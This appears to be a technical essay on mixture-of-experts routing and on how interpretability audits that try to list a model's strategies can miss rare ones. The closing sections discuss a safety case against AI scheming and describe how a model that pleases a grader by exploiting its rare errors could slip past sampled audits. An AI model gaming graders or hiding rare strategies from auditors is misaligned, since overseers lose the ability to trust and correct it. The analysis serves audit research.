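In the models discussed so far, any switch between mechanisms had to emerge from sums that vary continuously. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models have a switch built in. Each MoE layer replaces the single MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The other experts don't run. If separate modes exist anywhere, we should expect to find them here. The design is also widespread. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the top ten models with published designs in a public ranking of language models all used it.

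### How a router chooses experts

Suppose that h is the list of numbers that represents a token when it reaches an MoE layer. The router gives each expert a score by multiplying h by a matrix P of trained weights:

g = Ph

It then selects the k experts with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their outputs:

output = Σ wᵢ·Eᵢ(h), with wᵢ = exp(gᵢ) / Σ exp(gⱼ)

Both sums include only the selected experts. Some models calculate the weights slightly differently, and some also have shared experts that process every token. Most of the evidence comes from four open models.

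| Model | MoE layers | Experts per layer | Experts chosen per token | Possible choices in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 1.4 trillion |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 | 35,960 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 26 | 64 (plus 2 shared) | 6 | 75 million |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 4.4 billion |

If the router picked only one expert per token (k = 1), each layer would have separate modes by definition. With k = 8, the layer blends the outputs of eight experts in proportions that vary from token to token.

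The router makes a discrete choice of experts based on a continuous state. Suppose it selects two of four experts, A to D, whose scores are 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0. A and B run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If C's score rises just above 1.0, C replaces B and takes over its weight, while A's weight hardly changes. The output jumps, but only by 0.27 times the difference between C's output and B's. The expert that drops out is always the one with the lowest weight, so in a model that runs eight experts, a single swap affects at most an eighth of the total weight.

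*Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) shows that the set of selected experts can't change if every score moves by less than half the gap between the lowest score selected and the highest score rejected. In the example, that limit is 0.05. As long as the set stays the same, the weights on the chosen experts vary smoothly, according to *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026).

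The difference between hard selection and a smooth blend therefore depends on how many tokens lie near a tie. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) proves a version of this for a smooth rule that gives every expert some weight. As that rule gets steeper, the number of inputs near a tie determines how fast it converges to hard selection. These inputs play the same role as the mixed inputs in the earlier example of a gate between two mechanisms.

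### How much the choice matters

Routing would hardly count as choosing a strategy if different sets of experts did nearly the same thing. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do by overriding the router in Qwen3-30B-A3B, using correct solutions the model had written to hard maths problems. For each token, they drew 32 alternative sets of eight experts from the 32 highest-scoring experts, ran the last MoE layer with each set, and recorded the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

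| Average probability with the other sets | Share of tokens | Probability with the router's set | Probability with the best set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50% to 90% | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| 50% or less | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

The choice of experts made almost no difference for nearly four tokens in five. It mattered a lot on the hardest tokens, but there the router's set was the best of the 33 sets compared only 0.8% of the time. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to training, which scores only the experts that ran, so the router gets no signal when others would have done better. Retraining only the last layer's router changed how often two of the models solved competition problems.

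The 20-point gap in the last row makes the router look somewhat worse than it is, because the best of 33 sets will usually beat any one set chosen in advance. The router's set was usually middling, and it ranked in the top ten 36.7% of the time, slightly more often than the 30% expected by chance.

These substitutes were all experts that the router already rated highly. Arbitrary substitutes do far more damage. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) shuffled the experts in every layer of a small language model, so that tokens went to the wrong ones. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose about 54-fold. The two experiments changed different numbers of layers, but together they suggest that an expert can often be replaced by one with a similar score, though not by an unrelated one. If experts were separate modes, they would not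 have such close substitutes.

### Why tokens share experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that specialisation comes from how the model represents tokens, not from the router. In its simplest form, their argument is that for any two tokens

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖

where ‖P‖ is the most that the router can stretch any difference between states. Tokens with similar states therefore get similar scores. They prove a tighter bound that depends mainly on the directions in which real states vary most. The converse doesn't hold. The router discards most of the state, so tokens with very different states can also get similar scores. The researchers observed both patterns in five models.

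The theorem applies to the router's scores, not to which experts it selects. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that a small change in the state can alter the experts selected for a token whose scores are nearly tied, while the same change leaves another token's experts unchanged.

Training also pushes tokens towards experts for reasons unrelated to their content. Left alone, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others learn little. Many developers therefore add a load-balancing penalty to the training loss, often

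α · N · Σ fᵢ·Pᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With 16 experts and k = 1, the penalty is α if the tokens are spread evenly and 16α if they all go to one expert with certainty.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick study the effect of a load-balancing penalty in a simple model where every state is a shared part μ plus a part specific to the token. To balance the load, the router has to give μ the same score for every expert, so μ no longer affects the choice of expert. They saw signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with such a penalty, but not in models that balance their experts without one.

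Experts can adapt even to a division that no router has learned. Gu and colleagues trained a model whose routers kept their random starting weights. It averaged 45.1% on eight benchmarks, compared with 47.5% for the same design with trained routers. Its perplexity was clearly worse, at 16.1 against 12.9. A division among experts is therefore weak evidence that tasks are being separated along natural boundaries.

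### Do experts specialise by subject?

If experts were strategies for particular problems, two solutions to the same problem should activate mostly the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick collected solutions by 60 reasoning models to 30 competition maths problems, and compared which experts they activated in three MoE models. For each solution, they took the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the routing. Solutions to the same problem by different reasoning models shared only about 60% of these experts, about as many as solutions to different problems by the same reasoning model. Which reasoning model wrote a solution affected routing at least as much as which problem it solved.

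*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports even less division by subject. The researchers sorted the questions in the MMLU exam benchmark into nine subject areas and averaged the router's weights over each. In all three models they tested, roughly 93% of one area's top experts were also top experts for another, on average (a Jaccard index of about 0.87). They describe a "standing committee" of two to five experts per layer that ranks highly in nearly every area. In nine sample layers, these committees received between 29.7% and 70.5% of the routing weight. Switching off the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut the share of correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer.

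The study probably overstates the overlap, because the researchers generally recorded routing only at the last token of the prompt, and multiple-choice questions tend to end the same way whatever their subject. They also did not check whether switching off other heavily used experts would do as much damage.

Routing results measured while a model reads text may not apply when it writes. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that a difficult exam question and a passage about Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts in the later layers of gpt-oss-20b while the model read them. The patterns diverged once the model began to answer the question. Another model, which was not trained to reason at length, showed no comparable overlap.

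Expert use does appear to vary with the type of task when it is counted over all tokens. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Avinash, 2026) tested this in OLMoE, one of the models with a standing committee, using 80 prompts that asked for code, maths, stories or facts. The average similarity in expert use was 0.84 between prompts of the same type and 0.62 between prompts of different types. A simple classifier identified the type from expert use alone 92.5% of the time.

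A few experts may therefore run on almost all text while the rest vary with the kind of text. This is not enough for separate modes, and Avinash explicitly does not claim strict modularity. Code and stories also differ in vocabulary and punctuation, which could produce much of the difference in routing even if no expert specialized in either.

### What a single expert responds to

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) examined what individual experts process. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations down into features. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose it. They had a language model describe each feature, then sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning.

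An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one group, while 20 features chosen at random would cover 16.6 groups on average. The experts covered an average of 11.3 groups in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in one layer of OLMoE. One expert responded to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs". The exact numbers depend on how finely the researchers divided the descriptions, but the comparison with chance shows that experts have some thematic coherence without having a single theme.

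Lasy and colleagues call this superposed specialisation and offer two explanations. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering much. Load balancing may also split broad subjects among experts. If a small training batch contains mostly medical text, the router has to spread that text over all the experts to keep the load even.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) give a more favourable account in *The Expert Strikes Back*, where they describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. They gave a language model 20 passages in which an expert had an especially large effect on the residual stream, and asked it to describe the expert in one sentence. A second model used the description to separate ten passages where the expert was active from ten where other experts were. Most descriptions had an F1 score above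 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected.

The test was fairly easy. Lasy and colleagues point out that always answering "active" would score 0.67. In their own test, only 15% of the passages were positive, so the same answer would score 0.26. On that test, Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE, while descriptions that listed several unrelated features for each expert scored 0.49 and 0.60. The two accounts are compatible if an expert's strongest effects come from one of its functions and the router also uses it for many others.

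Herbst and colleagues also generated sentences in which an expert should promote a particular word. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to that word. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer for each token, so this shows little more than that the router had chosen the expert. They also found that late experts looked more specialised when the vocabulary was sorted into 5,000 groups than into ten. This result is partly built into the measure, because splitting groups more finely can never make an expert look less specialised.

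Most experts can still be mixed when a model has many more of them. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) studied a small model with 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. Each expert is about as simple as possible: it reads a single direction of the state and writes a single direction back. Only about 15% of the experts were clear specialists, and 65% were moderately mixed.

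The specialists had the effects their labels implied. Pushing the router towards an expert for time words such as "before" and "after" raised the probability of time words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. Switching off one expert for places cut the probability of place words by 23%, and rewriting that expert's output cut it by 46%. For two other categories, switching off the labelled expert changed almost nothing, because the router rarely selected it for the test prompts. These results fit the picture of many small parts, in which a single expert can shift the output towards a kind of word but doesn't carry out a whole task.

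### Reading behaviour from the router

Experts might still divide the work by what the model is doing instead of by subject. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, had a language model label each sentence or clause in Qwen3-30B-A3B's reasoning as planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion. They trained a simple classifier to predict the label at each token. Its average F1 was 0.659 using router scores from nine layers and 0.658 using the full state at the best single layer. Always guessing the most common label gave 0.096.

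The link between behaviours and experts held across subjects. For each behaviour, the researchers identified the ten most strongly associated experts in one layer on each of six datasets, including maths, code and common-sense questions. The average overlap between datasets (Jaccard index) was 0.51, compared with 0.20 when they shuffled the labels. For planning, reflection and conclusion, these ten experts carried 15% to 23% of the routing weight. Ten of the 128 experts would carry 8% if the weight were spread equally. Most of the weight went to other experts, so these groups are far from separate modes.

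Interventions also provide evidence against a planning module. Lowering selected experts' scores so that the router never chose them shortened the models' reasoning by a median of 30.4% across 16 model-benchmark combinations. Accuracy never fell by more than half a percentage point, even though every selected edit included experts associated with planning. Random edits of the same size lengthened the reasoning in 14 of the 16 cases, so the choice of experts mattered.

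But the models still made plans with their planning experts switched off. In one model, the researchers restarted the reasoning at points after it had reached an answer. With normal routing, the next plan opened a new approach in 23 cases and wrapped up in 23. With the planning experts switched off, it opened a new approach in 11 cases and wrapped up in 68. This change in the kind of plan is what one would expect from reweighting a blend. On maths problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching off the experts associated with reflection made the reasoning 5% longer and did not reduce the number of re-checks. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng accept that an expert's association with a behaviour does not establish what the expert controls.

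### Expert paths

A strategy could also correspond to a token's expert path, the sequence of experts that process it across the MoE layers. Ye and colleagues argue that paths have single meanings, unlike individual experts.

They begin by splitting the state at each layer into a part that the router can read and a part that it can't:

h = h_visible + h_blind, with P·h_blind = 0

Singular value decomposition finds the directions that the matrix P responds to, and h_visible is the part of h that lies along them. In gpt-oss-20b, the state h consists of 2,880 numbers, but the router takes only 32 weighted sums of them, so the visible part has at most 32 dimensions. Changing the rest of h, the blind part, cannot change the choice of experts at that layer, although the chosen experts still process both parts.

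Across six models, the visible part predicted the top expert at the same layer about 99% of the time, but the top expert at the next layer only about 35% of the time. The blind part predicted the next layer's top expert 65% to 75% of the time. Each layer therefore sorts tokens by different properties, based partly on information that the previous layer's router did not use. Most of the information about the text's language and the token's identity was in the blind part, especially in the middle layers.

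A path combines many of these coarse decisions. Ye and colleagues plotted the paths of 500 colons through Qwen3-30B-A3B and saw that the paths formed different bundles for colons in programming code, colons that introduce a list and colons in times such as 09:30. They then recorded the highest-scoring expert in each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens. Tokens with identical paths often had related meanings. One path grouped the English word "overseas" with two Chinese words for it, and another grouped words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages.

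To find out where this structure comes from, the researchers clustered tokens separately by the visible part, the blind part and the whole state, with 32 clusters per layer. They then grouped tokens that fell in the same cluster in all nine layers. With each method, at least 95% of the groups had a recognisable meaning. Ten tokens sampled from a group included an average of 4.3 different tokens when clustered by the visible part, 1.4 by the whole state and 1.1 by the blind part. The router seems to sort tokens more by their role in the text than by their spelling.

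This is good evidence that paths reflect meaning, but it doesn't show that each path is a procedure. Tokens with similar states get similar router scores, so two tokens that follow the same path through nine layers must have had fairly similar states throughout. The on/off patterns of ReLU neurons also group inputs by meaning, even though there are too many patterns for each to be a strategy. Ye and colleagues did not move tokens from one path to another to see whether the tokens' function changed. Their paths also leave out three of the four experts that gpt-oss-20b runs for each token at each layer.

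### Counting the paths

With 32 experts in each of nine layers, the number of possible paths is

32⁹ = 2⁴⁵ ≈ 3.5 × 10¹³

This is about 3.5 million possible paths for each of the 10 million tokens in the study. If a path records all four selected experts instead of only the top one, there are 35,960 possible combinations per layer and about 10⁴¹ possible paths through nine layers.

Models could in principle use only a few of these paths. Gu and colleagues looked for this in a model with 24 layers of 16 experts, which allow 16²⁴, or about 10²⁹, top-expert paths. They conclude that tokens cluster into a small fraction of the possible paths, but this would be true under any routing, because their 7.18 million tokens can occupy at most 7.18 million paths.

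Their own count shows very little reuse of paths. The tokens followed 6,263,708 different paths, so more than 5.3 million of them must have occurred exactly once. At least 74% of the tokens followed a path that no other token took, which suggests that most new tokens would also follow an unrecorded path. The researchers estimate the effective number of paths at 4.8 million, from an entropy of 22.2 bits. But a sample of this size can't give an entropy above 22.8 bits, so the true number could be far larger.

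Some paths are much more common than others, and the common ones have recognisable roles, such as handling punctuation, people's names or verbs of speech. Gu and colleagues also tested whether a short list of paths would be enough. In a variant where neighbouring layers share a router, they identified the most frequent paths after 1.25% of training and restricted routing to those paths for the rest.

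| Paths allowed | Average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% |
| 100 | 48.2% |
| 500 | 48.9% |
| No restriction | 48.7% |

A model can therefore learn to work well with only 500 paths, a number that a person could conceivably study one by one. But the experts had almost all of training to adapt to the restriction, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary model uses only 500 paths, or that it would still work well if the others were removed after training. The benchmarks are also fairly insensitive, since the model with random routers scored only a few points lower.

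Expert paths are therefore discrete, but there are too many to list in practice. Many of them must also differ only slightly, because a token's path can change when a single layer replaces one expert with another that has almost the same score.

### What carries over to dense models

A dense model has no router and runs its whole MLP on every token. Its neurons also take weighted sums of the state, so here too similar tokens will get similar treatment whether or not the model has separate strategies. Ye and colleagues suspect that dense models also separate information about which computation to run from the information it runs on, but without a router there is no exact way to split the state into those two parts.

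The findings about individual experts generalize less well. Herbst and colleagues tested how well a single neuron could identify each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a programming language. Neurons inside experts did better than neurons in dense models, and the advantage grew as models activated a smaller share of their experts. This suggests that dense models mix more functions in each neuron. However, they reported the best expert in the best layer for each concept. OLMoE has 1,024 experts to choose from, while a dense model has one MLP per layer, so OLMoE had more chances to score well. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent it, so the tokens were already partly sorted.

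In an MoE model, the router's selections show exactly which experts ran on a token, and researchers can change those selections directly. Dense models have no such record, so researchers have to estimate which parts mattered and decide where to draw the boundaries. Even in an MoE model, the record covers only part of the computation. Attention heads and any shared experts run on every token, and mechanisms such as copying from the prompt can blend in these components as they do in a dense model.

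## What goes wrong when an audit assumes that strategies can be listed?

Many audits group inputs that a model seems to process in the same way. A person then judges whether the strategy behind each group is sound. This can reduce thousands of explanations to a handful, but it supports a verdict on the whole model only if the groups cover every strategy the model uses.

### The classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag

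Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced this approach as spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's reactions. SpRAy has four steps:

1. Calculate a relevance map for each image, which shows how much each pixel contributed to the model's score for a class. The calculation works backwards from the output, dividing each neuron's share of the score among the neurons that fed into it. If a neuron's share is 6 and its two inputs contributed in a ratio of 2 to 1, they receive 4 and 2.
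2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size.
3. Group the maps by spectral clustering, which links similar maps and looks for sets with few links between them.
4. Check the eigenvalues, a series of numbers that the clustering produces. A large jump between neighbouring eigenvalues suggests well-separated groups, which the auditor then inspects.

When applied to an image classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse photos. In one group, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other signs of horse riding. In the other two, it relied on a copyright tag, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse photos. Adding the tag to a photo of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

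That classifier used an older technique called Fisher vectors and was not a neural network. A deep network trained for the same task ignored the tag, but SpRAy revealed a different fault. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make each image square, which was usually plain blue in aeroplane photos. People had already looked through relevance maps for all 20 classes without noticing the problem.

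Even this short list depends on the method that produced it. Two of the four horse groups involve the same tag, one in portrait photos and the other in landscape photos. SpRAy compares where the relevance falls in an image, so it can split what most people would call one strategy.

### From images to answers and reasoning traces

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) described each prediction by the concepts it relied on instead of by pixels. It modelled the predictions for each class as a mixture of bell-shaped clouds, each centred on a prototype, a typical way of recognising that class. For cartons, the main prototype relied on a watermark. A set of photos of cats in cartons stood out as unusual, but it got its own prototype only when the researchers allowed more prototypes.

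Allowing more prototypes also made them less stable across subsets of the data. To measure coverage, Dreyer and colleagues fitted eight prototypes to eight related animal classes and checked whether new predictions were assigned to the right prototype. Depending on the network, 56% to 71% were. This test measures how well the method sorts predictions into known groups, so it can't show how many groups are missing.

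Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, grouped a language model's answers. They sampled 500 answers to one question and described each by its meaning and by attribution scores. Their algorithm then chose the groups that minimised

H + β · [γ · D₁ + (1 − γ) · D₂]

H is the entropy of the group sizes, which tends to rise with the number of groups. D₁ and D₂ measure how much meaning and attribution vary within the groups, and γ sets their relative importance. A larger β favors more groups. For a question about who sang a certain song, the algorithm found three groups at β = 0.5, five at 0.75 and nine at 1. The three groups differed mainly in style, and the answers within each named many different singers, so an auditor who stopped at three groups would have learned more about formatting than about the model's mistakes.

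The groups did have some basis in the model. Strengthening or weakening the features behind each group's most typical answer moved the model's preference for that group's answers in the expected direction, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.39. Grouping answers by meaning alone gave correlations close to zero.

Results for reasoning traces, the steps that a model writes before answering, are mixed. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that behaviours such as reflection and backtracking occupy separable regions. But those regions contain directions that a sparse autoencoder learned, so they don't show that each sentence involves only one behaviour. *Learning How to Cube* (2026) used a language model to label 2,000 traces from logic problems by strategy, then clustered the traces by their wording. The best silhouette score was 0.088, which is very weak evidence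 of separate groups.

Grouping can also lead auditors to blame the wrong kind of reasoning. *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) groups sentences into modes of reasoning, such as calculating total costs, and gives each mode a correctness rate. If the final answer is wrong, every sentence in the trace counts as part of a failure. A harmless mode that is common in hard problems would therefore get a low correctness rate.

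### Safety arguments that need the whole list

An auditor can show that a model has a fault by finding one bad group. To show that the model is safe on every input, the auditor must show that every listed strategy is safe and that every input uses a listed strategy. The second claim is harder to support.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposes that if researchers could "identify and enumerate over all features" in a model, they could begin to show that certain harmful circuits don't exist. The main obstacle is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading them across shared neurons. The paper also notes that researchers don't know how many features to look for, and that understanding a model on a narrow set of inputs is unlikely to be enough.

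A longer list may not be more complete. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features describe it fully, but a method with too much capacity might list the nine coloured shapes instead. With ten properties that each take ten values, the same mistake would turn 100 features into 10 billion. The essay also argues that a model may follow a rule without representing it anywhere. For example, a chess program could move its knights correctly because many small circuits together produce legal moves. A list of the program's features would then omit the rule.

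Some safety arguments depend on covering every route to harm instead of listing a model's internal strategies. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because every route to such harm requires both situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and the model lacked at least one of these.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers looked for routes to harm that the safety case had missed. They pointed to the trading firm Knight Capital, where one faulty software release in 2012 sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The case shows that one bad change can get past ordinary controls without skilled concealment, which weakens the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. Because it was an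 accident, though, it doesn't show that a scheming model could do the same on purpose.

### How much does a sample miss?

If a model uses a strategy on a fraction p of inputs, an auditor who draws n inputs at random will miss it completely with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model uses a strategy on 1 input in 10,000, an audit has a 37% chance of missing it after 10,000 random samples and a 5% chance after 30,000. In general, an audit needs about 3/p samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least once a strategy used on a fraction p of inputs. In a service that handles a million requests a day, the model would use the 1-in-10,000 strategy about 100 times a day.

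Seeing a strategy once is rarely enough, because a clustering algorithm needs several examples to form a group. If it needs five, 30,000 samples give only an 18% chance of finding the strategy, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 92,000 samples. Finding all of a model's strategies is even harder. If a model has 100 strategies this rare, 30,000 samples will miss five of them entirely on average, and the chance of seeing all 100 even once is below 1%.

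Some methods also discard rare cases deliberately. *ReasonOps* (2026) sorts common phrases from 44,662 reasoning traces into general moves, and ignores any phrase found in fewer than 100 traces. A phrase used in one trace in 1,000 would appear in about 45 of them, so it would be ignored. This cutoff is reasonable for studying common moves, but not for finding rare, dangerous ones. Averaging has a similar effect on circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* notes that a circuit for a whole dataset may only partly recover a mechanism that few examples use.

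An auditor doesn't know p for a strategy nobody has seen, but can estimate how common unseen strategies are in total. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea. The Good–Turing estimate is

share of new inputs that will use an unseen strategy ≈ N₁/n

where N₁ is the number of strategies that appeared exactly once in the sample. If 10,000 inputs reveal 50 strategies and three of them appeared only once, about 0.03% of new inputs should use a strategy that isn't on the list.

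The estimate works because the expected unseen share after n draws equals the expected number of strategies that appear exactly once in n + 1 draws, divided by n + 1. A strategy with frequency pᵢ is absent from n draws and then appears in the next with probability pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The probability that it appears exactly once in n + 1 draws is n + 1 times as large, because the single appearance could come at any draw. Summing both probabilities over all strategies gives the result.

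When a model uses many rare combinations of parts, a large share of new inputs will use unseen combinations even after many samples. If a model used 10 million combinations equally often, about 90% of new inputs would still use an unseen combination after a million samples, and 37% would after 10 million. Expert paths in mixture-of-experts models are a real example, since most of the recorded tokens took a path that no other recorded token took.

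The estimate also fails if the grouping method doesn't allow one-off cases. With k-means, for example, an unusual input usually joins the nearest large group. A minimum-frequency cutoff removes one-off cases. Either way, N₁ can be zero no matter how much is missing.

Even a correct estimate applies only to the kind of inputs in the sample. In *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023) studied a network that classified photos of skin lesions. In the training data, 1.5% of the photos of one diagnosis contained a coloured patch, and the network had learned to use it. A random sample of 700 photos of that diagnosis would have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of containing no patches. But the researchers imagined an auditor who had 700 photos without patches, as might happen if the photos came from another hospital, and no number of extra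 photos from that source would have revealed the fault.

People may also choose inputs to make a model fail. *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a theoretical study of superposition, points out that a guarantee tested on random inputs covers only typical use.

### What a list is worth under each picture

The value of a list depends on which of the four pictures fits the model.

| Picture | What a list can establish | Effect of removing a flawed item | How the audit fails |
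|---|---|---|---|
| Separate modes | How the model handles any input that uses a listed strategy | One group of inputs fails or falls back on a backup | A rare strategy is missing |
| Weighted blend | Which mechanisms contribute, but not in what proportions | Most answers change, including sound ones | An untested mixture gives a bad answer |
| Many small parts | What individual parts do | Other combinations of parts may still cause the same harm | Harmless parts combine in a harmful way |
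| Continuous family | How the model handles typical examples | The result depends on where the auditor drew the boundary | Behaviour drifts between the examples |

Sampling more inputs helps most with separate modes, because each new strategy that the auditor finds settles a whole class of inputs.

When a network uses a weighted blend of mechanisms, an audit can list all of them and still fail. Suppose one mechanism gives "car" a lead of 2 over "horse" on every photo of a car, and another adds between 0 and 4 to the score for "horse", depending on how clear a copyright tag is. The network's answer is wrong whenever the tag adds more than 2. An auditor who tested only photos with faint tags could identify both mechanisms and never see an error.

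Removing a flawed mechanism from a blend can also remove legitimate evidence. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) developed a successor to SpRAy that divides the evidence for a class among several subspaces, or sets of directions in activation space. The researchers corrected a model by subtracting the flawed subspaces' contribution from its score, but this also removed some legitimate evidence that those subspaces contained.

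In the earlier example of many small mechanisms, a network uses 20 of its 1,000 mechanisms on each input. If it chose them at random, a sample of 10,000 inputs would include each mechanism about 200 times and 98% of all possible pairs, but only 7% of the possible groups of three and almost none of the full combinations of 20. Real networks don't combine mechanisms at random, so an auditor may see more of the combinations that matter. The auditor would still need a reason to believe that harm never depends on three or more mechanisms acting together.

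When strategies form a continuous family, an auditor can keep adding examples to the list without reaching a natural stopping point. As the essay on the strong feature hypothesis points out, a large enough dictionary could have one entry for every data point. Such a dictionary would cover the whole sample without explaining anything about the next input.

### Is an incomplete list good enough?

SpRAy did find real faults without a complete list, and so did the prototypes. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adds that explaining a single test image can be enough to expose a classifier that relies on a copyright tag. These results are a good reason to carry out such audits, but the tag was easy to find. It appeared on a fifth of the horse photos, so a random sample of 20 would have missed it only about 1% of the time. It was also visible and obviously out of place.

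Other faults are harder to recognise. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues in images, trained models to rely on them, and tested three types of explanation. None was effective when the user didn't know the cue, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Maps of important pixels also sometimes made a model appear to rely on a false cue when it didn't. An audit based on an incomplete list can therefore reveal faults, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model has none.

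Coarse groups may be enough when the auditor is worried about one specific harm. For example, an auditor who only wants to know whether a model uses the tag to recognise horses doesn't need to know how many other ways it has of recognising them. In the work on subspaces, one subspace separated flawed from sound predictions with an AUROC of 0.909, meaning that a random flawed case scored higher than a random sound one 91% of the time. The score is useful for choosing cases to examine, but it would produce many false alarms. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 90% of the flawed cases would also flag 27% of the sound ones.

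The auditor also has to know the harm in advance and have examples of it. Even then, there may be several routes to the same harm, so the auditor still faces the problem of completeness, though on a smaller scale.

Whether a coarse list of strategies is good enough depends on the decision. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that decision-makers identify the simplifications in a safety argument, justify why each is true enough for the decision, and record what they don't understand and whether it matters. An auditor could treat "these are the model's strategies" as one such simplification. Others could then challenge the assumption, but the auditor would still lack the evidence to support it.

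### Changing the model to fit the list

Instead of extending the list to cover the model, developers could restrict the model to what the list covers. Linhardt and colleagues tried this by weakening the parts of a network that were mostly inactive on the auditor's data. They multiplied each neuron's activation a by

c = E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ)

where E[a²] is the average squared activation on those data and λ sets the strength of the pruning. With λ = 1, a neuron with an average of 9 keeps 90% of its activation, while one with an average of 0.01 keeps 1%. Because one neuron can serve both sound and flawed strategies, a second version prunes combinations of neurons instead.

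The second version raised accuracy on skin photos with patches by more than 10 percentage points without reducing accuracy on clean ones. Retraining the network on clean photos barely helped with the patches. But pruning didn't remove the fault completely, and it brought no improvement in a test with bicycle photos. With small samples, it also tended to remove features the network needed for legitimate but unusual cases. The method can't distinguish a rare fault from a rare skill if neither appears in the auditor's data.

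Developers could also train models with more separable parts from the start. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a penalty on activations eliminated superposition in small networks but raised their loss. The paper predicts a large increase in loss for real models, though it suggests that mixture-of-experts designs might reduce it. So far, most individual experts in these designs still respond to several unrelated things.

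Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, made a more limited change by giving the routers a shared memory of 128 numbers that the experts can't read. Each layer adds to this memory, so an auditor can calculate exactly how much each earlier layer contributed, through the memory, to a later choice of expert. The memory added less than 1% to the computation and hardly affected how well the models predicted text. Removing its influence changed the chosen experts in 88% of decisions in one family of models and 70% in another.

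The routers also take the ordinary state as input, so the memory explains only part of each routing choice. The memory makes routing easier to trace but doesn't reduce the number of strategies. The small model that Gu and colleagues restricted to 500 expert paths comes closer to having a list a person could check, but its attention heads could still combine information in many ways on any path.

### From copyright tags to pleasing a grader

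Auditors of advanced models worry about strategies such as pleasing a grader, where a model produces whatever the scoring process rewards, even if it is wrong. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a similar but simpler strategy in a network that played the video game Pinball. The network had learned to nudge the table so that the ball kept passing over a high-scoring switch, and its relevance maps showed that it ignored the flippers. The strategy was easy to find because the network used it throughout the game, in plain view of anyone watching.

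Pleasing a grader could be much harder to detect, because it produces the same answer as solving the task wherever the grader is right. Suppose the grader is wrong on 1% of tasks and the model exploits 1% of those errors. The strategy then affects the output on 1 task in 10,000, and an auditor who checks 10,000 random tasks has a 37% chance of never encountering it. An auditor who does encounter it would still have to notice that the approved answer was wrong.

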